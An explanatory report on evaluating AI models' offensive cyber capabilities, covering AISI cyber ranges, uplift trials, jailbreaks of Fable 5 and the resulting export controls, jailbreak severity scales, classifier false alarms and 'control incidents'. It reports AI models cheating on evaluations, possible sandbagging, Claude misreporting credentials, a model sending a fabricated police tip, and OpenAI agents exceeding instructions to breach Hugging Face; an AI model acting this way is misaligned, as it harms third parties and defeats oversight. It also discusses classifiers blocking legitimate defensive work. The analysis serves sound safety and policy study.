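AISI's Zero Energy test simulates a company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately built-in route to victory. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and protective software on its machines. To win, a model must obtain a scrambled form of the password for the research area's main administrator account.

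On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A result of 12 of 12 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, but it is much stronger evidence of reliability than any result from The Last Ones.

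The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $429 and took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The network was less secure than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The models still had no login details and had to devise their own way through. AISI plans to fix the router and test models from both outside and inside the network.

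### Trials with people

To measure uplift, AISI commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted three complete attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had none.

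The AI tools made little measurable difference to whether people completed an attack. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Refusals also slowed people down, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that group had to follow up three or more times.

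Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the tools had no effect. Suppose 40 novices had AI, another 40 didn't, and about half of each group succeeded. The margin of error on the difference in success rates would be about 22 percentage points. A trial of that size could easily miss a real benefit of 18 points.

The findings soon went out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude act as an agent. Using models from early 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

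Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That is plausible, but researchers, not novices, ran the test, and there was no comparison group. One model also used progress that another model had made earlier on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning to companies that don't clean up fully after a break-in. It is a problem for testers too, because a model that starts from another's progress will look more capable than it is.

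Evidence from hacking competitions suggests that experts benefit more from AI than novices do. Hack The Box, which runs such competitions, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents and less skilled teams did worse, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that many teams ended up handing whole tasks to an AI assistant, which helped people who knew enough to give it detailed instructions.

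In RAND's trial, by contrast, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants. The trial assigned AI tools at random, so it is better suited to isolating their effect than a competition, where teams that use agents may differ from the others in many ways. But the difference RAND found between the two groups was uncertain. Better agents may also matter more than either result, because an agent that can do the whole job no longer needs detailed instructions.

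Trials with people take months, and new models appear in the meantime. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials. The solutions it describes include shared libraries of tasks, which could make it quicker to repeat a trial with a new model.

### Time horizons

Scores from different tests are hard to combine, and models eventually score near the maximum on each test. Some evaluators therefore express a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's test.

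To estimate a time horizon, evaluators first record or estimate how long experts take on each task. They then run the model on all the tasks and fit a curve to its success rate as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to the chosen success rate.

Suppose a model succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, or odds of 1 to 1, and its odds double each time the task length halves. Its odds are then 2 to 1 for a 30-minute task and 4 to 1, or 80%, for a 15-minute task. The model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so two horizons are comparable only if they use the same success rate.

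In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons for cyber tasks were doubling every eight months. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same rate for progress in some areas. By February 2026, AISI had revised its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The revision raises the estimated yearly growth in the horizon from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. At a doubling every 4.7 months, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. The newer Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt, about eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. AISI said it was too early to tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

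The suite can't measure how far Mythos Preview's horizon extends, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. It also has only six long tasks, and AISI had only a few human timings for them. Across the whole suite, AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

Other researchers have found similar growth rates. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reported a doubling time of about five months. Lyptus Research put it at 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

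Their estimates of the horizon itself differ far more. Peters found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of June 2025. If that doubled every five months, it would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, but Lyptus found about three hours for two models released that month. Progress may have sped up, but the studies also used different tasks and methods. For example, Peters gave each model a single attempt, while Lyptus allowed each one two million tokens. The studies are therefore more reliable on whether models are improving quickly than on exactly how long an attack models can carry out.

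### How the set-up changes a score

AISI's time horizons depend on the token limit it chooses, which it deliberately set low, at 2.5 million per task. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with that limit, and all six on every attempt without it. Across the whole suite, removing the limit raises the best models' success rates so much that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

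AISI accepts this distortion because a fixed limit makes old and new models comparable. But newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a low limit can also hide progress. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined ten models on 71 of AISI's CTF tasks with up to 50 million tokens each. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit. The researchers recommend reporting scores at a range of token budgets, from what a petty criminal could afford to what a well-funded state could.

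A model's score also depends on how many tries it gets, especially if it learns whether each one worked. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. Letting the models answer repeatedly without feedback raised their average score by 39%. When they learned whether each answer was right, the average score doubled. Hackers often get this kind of feedback automatically, since they can see whether a password has worked. But an attacker who keeps guessing may set off an alarm.

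Tools such as internet access can help a model solve a task or cheat on it. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests because real attackers have it. AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was the most likely to search the internet for solutions. If testers don't notice, a model that looked up the answer gets the same credit as one that found the flaw itself.

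AISI tightened its controls on internet access after some agents took action against real people during a test, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI ran Zero Energy with no internet access. This restriction prevents an agent from looking up the answers, but it also prevents the agent from reading manuals, so an offline score may understate what an attacker with the same model could do.

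Switching off safeguards can also affect comparisons between models. AISI and CAISI switched them off for the American models they compared with Kimi K3, whose own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison is a fair test of ability, but it exaggerates the advantage an ordinary criminal would get from choosing an American model.

A model may also notice that it is being tested. AISI found that an agent in a sealed test environment could identify the institute by name, despite measures to prevent this. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and its score would then understate its ability. It might also take risks that it would avoid on a real network. OpenAI tests whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its limits, and acknowledges that such awareness restricts what those tests can show. The same doubt applies to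 tests of ability if the model has any reason to hide what it can do.

### From a score to a real network

AISI drew a narrow conclusion from Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones, which was that the model could attack at least some small, weakly defended networks once it had access. To support a broader claim, that a model can break into well-run companies, a range would need several features that existing ones mostly lack:

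1. The attack should start outside the network. In The Last Ones it starts inside, and the router mistake in Zero Energy had much the same effect.
2. Nobody should have planted a route. Zero Energy meets this condition and The Last Ones doesn't.
3. Defenders should watch the network and respond. Neither range had any, so a model could set off every alarm and carry on. Zero Energy did have automatic protection on its machines.
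4. There should be several networks of different kinds. Zero Energy ran entirely on the fictional company's own premises, while most organisations now depend on cloud services.
5. The model should be one that attackers can get. AISI switched off the safeguards for Zero Energy, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released version.

The last condition may matter less over time. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. If the gap stays that small, an ability that only testers can use today could be available to anyone within a year.

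Some real networks may be easier to attack than simulated ranges. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against reading the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A company running a server nobody has updated for years could be an easier target than Zero Energy.

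A range result is best seen as one part of a longer calculation:

chance of a successful attack = chance of getting in × chance of completing the attack from inside × chance that defenders don't stop it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker using a model has a 10% chance of getting into a company's network, a 60% chance of completing the attack from there, and a 30% chance of escaping the defenders. The overall chance is 1.8%, so attacks on 1,000 similar companies would succeed about 18 times. A range like The Last Ones measures only the 60%. If a better model raised that to 100%, the number of successful attacks would rise to 30. If the model also got better at avoiding detection, the number could rise much further, but a range without defenders would not measure that improvement.

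### The 2025 espionage campaign

Real attacks include the defenders and untidy networks that ranges leave out. In the best-known case, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, suspected Chinese state-sponsored spies used Claude. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions.

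The campaign does not prove that AI can break into well-defended organisations by itself. Anthropic was the main source for the account, and security researchers complained that it hadn't published the technical traces others would need to check its claims. Anthropic also said that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, so the operators couldn't rely on its reports.

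The share of the work that Claude did also doesn't measure uplift. Suppose a team of spies would normally spend 100 hours on an intrusion, and an agent does 90 hours of that work for them. If the spies would have got in anyway, the agent has freed their time for other attacks but hasn't made that intrusion more likely to succeed.

The campaign shows that a model can help attackers before it can finish a range. It took place months before any model completed The Last Ones, and at about the same time as RAND's trial, which found little measurable benefit for less skilled people using models of that generation. Professional spies could choose the targets, correct the model's mistakes and take over when it got stuck. A low score on a range is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless when experts use it.

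There is still little evidence from more recent attacks. Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services to governments, says that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Records from the victims would be more useful than further reports from companies that sell AI or security services, because the records could show how the attackers got in, how long they stayed and whether anyone noticed.

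## When safeguards against misuse count as adequate

Whether a model is secure from misuse depends on the version that people can use, with its safeguards on. A model can be secure in this sense and still have a dangerous capability, as long as the wrong people can't access it.

Developers' policies are clearer about when a model needs safeguards than about when those safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual procedure among the industry group's members, who include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. As in OpenAI's framework, a company adds safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold and could enable serious harm without them. Since any safeguard will sometimes fail, the company must also decide which failures it can accept.

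### Ways to withhold a capability

In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. In *Explained*, Kumari attributes jailbreaks to a conflict between this training and the model's general tendency to follow instructions. For example, a model that normally refuses to write ransomware might agree if the user says it is for a scene in a novel.

A classifier is separate from the model, so it might detect the ransomware even though the story about the novel has misled the model. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user can still get an answer, but from a model that would be less useful to an attacker.

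Developers can also limit who gets access to a model. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. OpenAI also has tiers of access; for example, it gave GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers first.

Approving users helps with a problem that classifiers can't solve alone. A security firm a bank hires to break into its network does much the same things as a criminal. Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, which a classifier can't reliably tell from the request. The company therefore sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories by how much they could help attackers and defenders.

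| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests (authorised break-ins), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
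| Benign | Debugging, installing updates, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones exactly, so it deliberately blocks many low-risk requests too and calls this buffer a "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers may then reach only harmless requests. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

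The company also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to help investigate jailbreaks. It expects each of its safeguards to fail sometimes, and relies on the others to limit the damage.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. The government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted by Reuters reporter Freifeld.

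After the government learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reported that his letter required a licence to transfer the models to any foreign destination or foreign person. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, even those in the United States.

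Freifeld reported that the letter warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security problem. It arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

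In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown considers the legal basis for the order new in several ways. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. The military intelligence rule it cited covers particular countries, but the order applied to every foreigner. Mayer Brown also reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and were not required to.

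Security professionals mostly sided with Anthropic in public. More than 120 security professionals and other technology workers signed an open letter dated 14 June asking the government to lift the controls and adopt a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the controls. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but the government knew who would be using it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

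Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks in the models and address them
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models
- tell the government about any malicious activity

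Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time.

The government's motives are still partly unclear. Some reports said officials feared a China-linked group might use the bypass to reach Mythos, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* cautions that this claim rests on anonymous sources. Axios reported the administration's claim that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. If that was the main complaint, officials may have cared as much about how the company responded as about the bypass itself.

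### Two arguments about one bypass

The government has not published its full reasoning. Lutnick's letters and the press reports suggest an argument like this:

1. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 is dangerous.
2. The Amazon researchers got past the safeguards.
3. If someone can get past the safeguards, attackers can obtain the dangerous capability.
4. Therefore, Fable 5 is not secure.

Anthropic accepts the first premise. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It also accepts the second, although it describes the result as a borderline case in which the model did routine defensive work. Its own argument starts from a different standard:

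1. Safeguards are adequate if they stop attackers from gaining abilities they couldn't get elsewhere.
2. With the bypass, Fable 5 did only what other public models do without one.
3. Therefore, the bypass gave attackers nothing new, and the safeguards were still adequate.

Anthropic and the government disagree on whether any bypass makes a model insecure, or only one that unlocks a capability unique to that model. Anthropic judges a bypass by the uplift it provides. Under the government's third premise, a bypass matters even if the first person to use it gained nothing, because it shows that the safeguard has a flaw.

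The government and Anthropic also disagree about what the bypass unlocked. Gold reported for CNN, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, that the government described the bypass as a way to give Fable 5 Mythos-level capabilities. If the government is right, Fable 5 fails both standards. If Anthropic is right, Fable 5 fails only if every bypass counts as a failure.

The published evidence favours Anthropic on this point but doesn't settle it. Anthropic found that three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could reproduce the one exploit the researchers obtained. But this comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. If flaws are easy to find, strong and weak models will both find them, and the test will show no difference between the models. A more informative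 test would use the bypass on software with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. If Fable 5 still missed them or refused to look, Anthropic's second premise would be much stronger.

Both standards have awkward consequences. Anthropic argues that withdrawing a model over any bypass would essentially stop developers from releasing new models, because some jailbreaks are probably unavoidable. An official could reply that the strict standard should apply only to models as capable as Mythos, and that holding those back might be right. That reply is consistent, but the government didn't act on it for long. It let Fable 5 return after Anthropic fixed one bypass, even though the company still expected people to find others.

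Anthropic's standard, like any comparison with existing tools, becomes more lenient as other companies release stronger models. A bypass that unlocked an ability unique to Fable 5 would no longer matter under this standard once a competitor released an equally capable model without safeguards, even though hospitals would then be more exposed.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Software companies use a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, to rate how serious a vulnerability is. Jailbreaks had no equivalent in June, so Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate the Amazon researchers' finding. On 30 June, Anthropic said it was working on a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an early draft within days, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

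The draft scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
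- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Capability gain matters most. If it is zero, the assessors rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. They may raise the final rating above the calculated one, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in software used worldwide that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. The gain from the same jailbreak today would be zero because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw.

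On Anthropic's account of the facts, the Fable bypass would be rated CJS-0. If the bypass gave users Mythos-level help, it would score near the top for capability gain. The two sides could therefore have used the scale to identify which fact to check. They would still have disagreed about standards, because the scale requires added capability for any rating above zero, which matches Anthropic's view. An official who thinks every bypass is a warning would have no reason to be reassured by a zero.

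In November 2026, a wider group, the Frontier Model Forum, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It uses almost the same four criteria as the earlier version, each scored from zero to three. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it lets the model attack about as well as one with no safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* found the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the second. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime, so neither version was yet an agreed standard.

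The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero may still be harmful and need attention under a company's ordinary policies. A jailbreak that is no better than the alternatives can still be very dangerous if the alternatives are dangerous too.

Assessors also have to decide what counts as an existing tool. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with models that needed no jailbreak. But if criminals can easily jailbreak a rival model, they can use its full abilities too. Including that model would make the comparison more realistic, but one company's weak safeguards would then lower the severity rating of jailbreaks of other companies' models.

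### What a failed search for jailbreaks shows

On 29 July, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, published an independent comparison of four models' safeguards, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI attacked each model with 1,000 random combinations of publicly documented techniques and 500 combinations guided by experts. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if the attack worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

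| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, random combinations succeeded 63 times in 1,000 (about 6%), while expert-guided ones succeeded 385 times in 500 (77%). A company that tests its safeguards only with automatic attacks could therefore greatly underestimate what a skilled attacker would achieve.

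The results support Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 had unusually strong safeguards. If none of 1,500 attacks succeeds, a standard rule of thumb puts the true success rate below 0.2% (3 in 1,500) with 95% confidence. But that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and FAR.AI describes its attacks as basic. In August, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reported that a universal jailbreak had made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models on which FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak.

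An attacker needs only one model that is both capable enough and easy to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that the security of the ecosystem depends greatly on the frontier models with the weakest safeguards that attackers can access. This applies most to tasks that all four models can do. If only Fable 5 can find a certain kind of flaw, an attacker gains nothing by switching to Grok 4.5, and Fable's safeguards still protect people.

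Newer models have not closed the gap completely. In November, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, put the chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. As with prompt injection, someone who can keep trying without losing their account has a much better chance.

### The cost of strictness

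Developers can make classifiers stricter, but stricter classifiers also block more legitimate requests. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier blocks 95% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones. A million requests would then divide as follows.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

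About 99% of the blocked requests are legitimate. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks:

legitimate share of blocked requests = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*)

Catching more of the malicious requests hardly changes the result, because there are so few of them. Even if the classifier caught all 100, about 99% of the blocked requests would still be legitimate. For half of the blocked requests to be malicious, the classifier could wrongly block only about 1 in 10,500 legitimate requests.

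For the average user, the figure is less serious than it sounds, because only 1 request in 100 would be blocked. But some users would get more false alarms than others. A novelist might never get one, while a hospital technician who checks software for flaws could get them every day.

Real error rates are harder to find. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, according to Winsome Marketing. Outsiders can't work out from this how often the classifiers were wrong, because a session can include many requests and they don't know how many sessions were malicious. The figure also predates the new classifier, which Anthropic admits flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

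#### Defenders who are refused help

Anthropic's list of blocked tasks is the clearest evidence that defenders lose out. The list includes penetration tests and bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find and report flaws. Anthropic blocks this work even though it describes it as part of cybersecurity professionals' daily work. It also says that many users have complained that Fable's safeguards are too broad.

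The June shutdown affected defenders even more directly. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for about two weeks, although nobody had reported that they were misusing it. Axios reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. None of this shows how many flaws went unrepaired as a result, so it isn't enough to compare the harm with the benefit.

The usual reply is that a false alarm costs far less than a severe attack. Suppose a stricter version of the classifier above catches 99% of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 3% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks four more malicious ones and about 20,000 more legitimate ones, or roughly 5,000 extra false alarms for each extra malicious request. If a false alarm wastes $2 of someone's time, each extra malicious request costs $10,000 to stop. That is worth paying if even 1 in 100 of those requests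 would have led to a $5 million attack, because stopping each one would prevent an average of $50,000 in damage.

The reply is sound if the blocked attacker can't get equally good help from another model. If they can, blocking them prevents almost no damage to offset the false alarms. The reply also counts a false alarm only as wasted time, but a defender who gives up may leave a flaw open for an attacker to find. In the example, if 1 in 10,000 of the extra false alarms led to a $5 million attack in this way, the stricter classifier would cause about $10 million in damage while preventing only $200,000.

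Without a strict classifier, Anthropic may have to release a model later. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Anthropic started with a very broad biology classifier so that people could use the model while the company worked on a more precise one. Waiting for the more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The same reasoning could apply to cybersecurity, since a defender may prefer a model that refuses some requests to no model.

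Giving approved defenders a less restricted model would avoid many false alarms, but someone has to choose them. A large bank is more likely to be approved than a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software that the bank relies on. After the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". Approval can also fail if a criminal steals an approved user's login details. The criminal then gets the less restricted model, and his requests may look like the work the developer approved.

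## AI agents that exceed their instructions

Vetting a model's users does not stop an agent from breaking into someone's computers while working for an approved user. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. Nobody had hijacked the agents, which staff were running to measure their hacking ability. Three months later, three US agencies named such events "control incidents" and published advice on handling them.

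### What counts as a control incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026, defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only limits that the operator imposed to define the agent's task or to ensure human oversight.

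The definition doesn't say how serious an action must be to count as "significant". An action can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the organisation, so an agent could cause a control incident by switching off its own monitor. The agencies leave severity scores for future work. Until those scores exist, one company might report behaviour that another would not.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The definition doesn't mention the agent's beliefs or motives, which makes it simpler to apply, because investigators can usually establish what an agent did more easily than why it did it.

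Explicit limits are those the operator has stated, such as "attack only these three machines". Implicit limits are too obvious to need stating, as when a cleaner knows not to sell the furniture. If only explicit limits counted, the definition would miss any harmful act that the operator had failed to foresee. But implicit limits are easy to dispute afterwards. A company could claim that its agent broke an unstated rule when its own instructions were careless or, to avoid a report, deny that any such rule existed.

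The NSA's own announcement (2026) described control incidents differently, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". Suppose an employee asks an agent for a colleague's salary, and the agent gets around the company's access controls to find it. The employee wanted that information, so the action may fall within the user's intent. But the company operates the agent and never authorised the action, so it could be a control incident under the joint definition, unless the employee counts as an adversary.

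### The source and the target

US law already defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas an AI system is the source of a control incident. If a developer's agent breaks into a hospital's network, the developer has had a control incident and the hospital a cybersecurity incident.

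An agent can also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for instance by making an unauthorised payment or moving machinery. In one case that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents can overlap because the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident also includes violations of security policies and acceptable use policies. If a company's policy forbids agents to email outsiders, an agent that does so may have caused both kinds of incident, even if the email reveals nothing confidential.

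### Four test cases

| Case | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden line in an email makes an agent forward a bank statement | No, an adversary instructed it | Yes |
| An agent attacks a real company after its operator tells it that everything is simulated | Probably | Yes |
| An agent breaks into another company to complete its assigned task | Yes | Yes |
| Staff find a gap in a test environment just before an agent would have used it | No, a near-miss | Only if the danger was imminent |

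The agencies treat actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed. This separates hijacked agents, which need better protection from outsiders, from agents that exceed their limits by themselves, which may need different training. But investigators may not know at first which kind they are dealing with. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises a sponsored article in which an expert at the security company BeyondTrust makes this objection. He points out that an agent's intent is often unknown when an incident occurs, whereas investigators do have its identity, permissions and record of actions.

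TechRadar reports a real instance of the simulation case, in which Anthropic's test machines were on the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The operator meant to confine the attack to a simulation, and the agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a misconfiguration that human error introduced. Both points support treating the case as a control incident, although one could argue that the operator instructed the attack by telling the agent to break into the target. The case is hardest to classify if nothing the agent saw suggested that the target was real, because the agent then broke no limit that it could have recognised.

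An agent that breaks into another company's systems to complete its task is a much clearer case of exceeding instructions. An instruction to reach a goal doesn't authorise every means of reaching it, just as a manager who tells a salesman to win a contract hasn't authorised him to bribe the customer.

A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. The distinction depends on whether the agent broke its limits, not on whether it harmed anyone. If an agent submits malicious code to a public software project and a volunteer rejects it, that is a control incident, not a near-miss.

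### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a flag. According to the instructions, other approaches would fail. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards, each supposed to work alone.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

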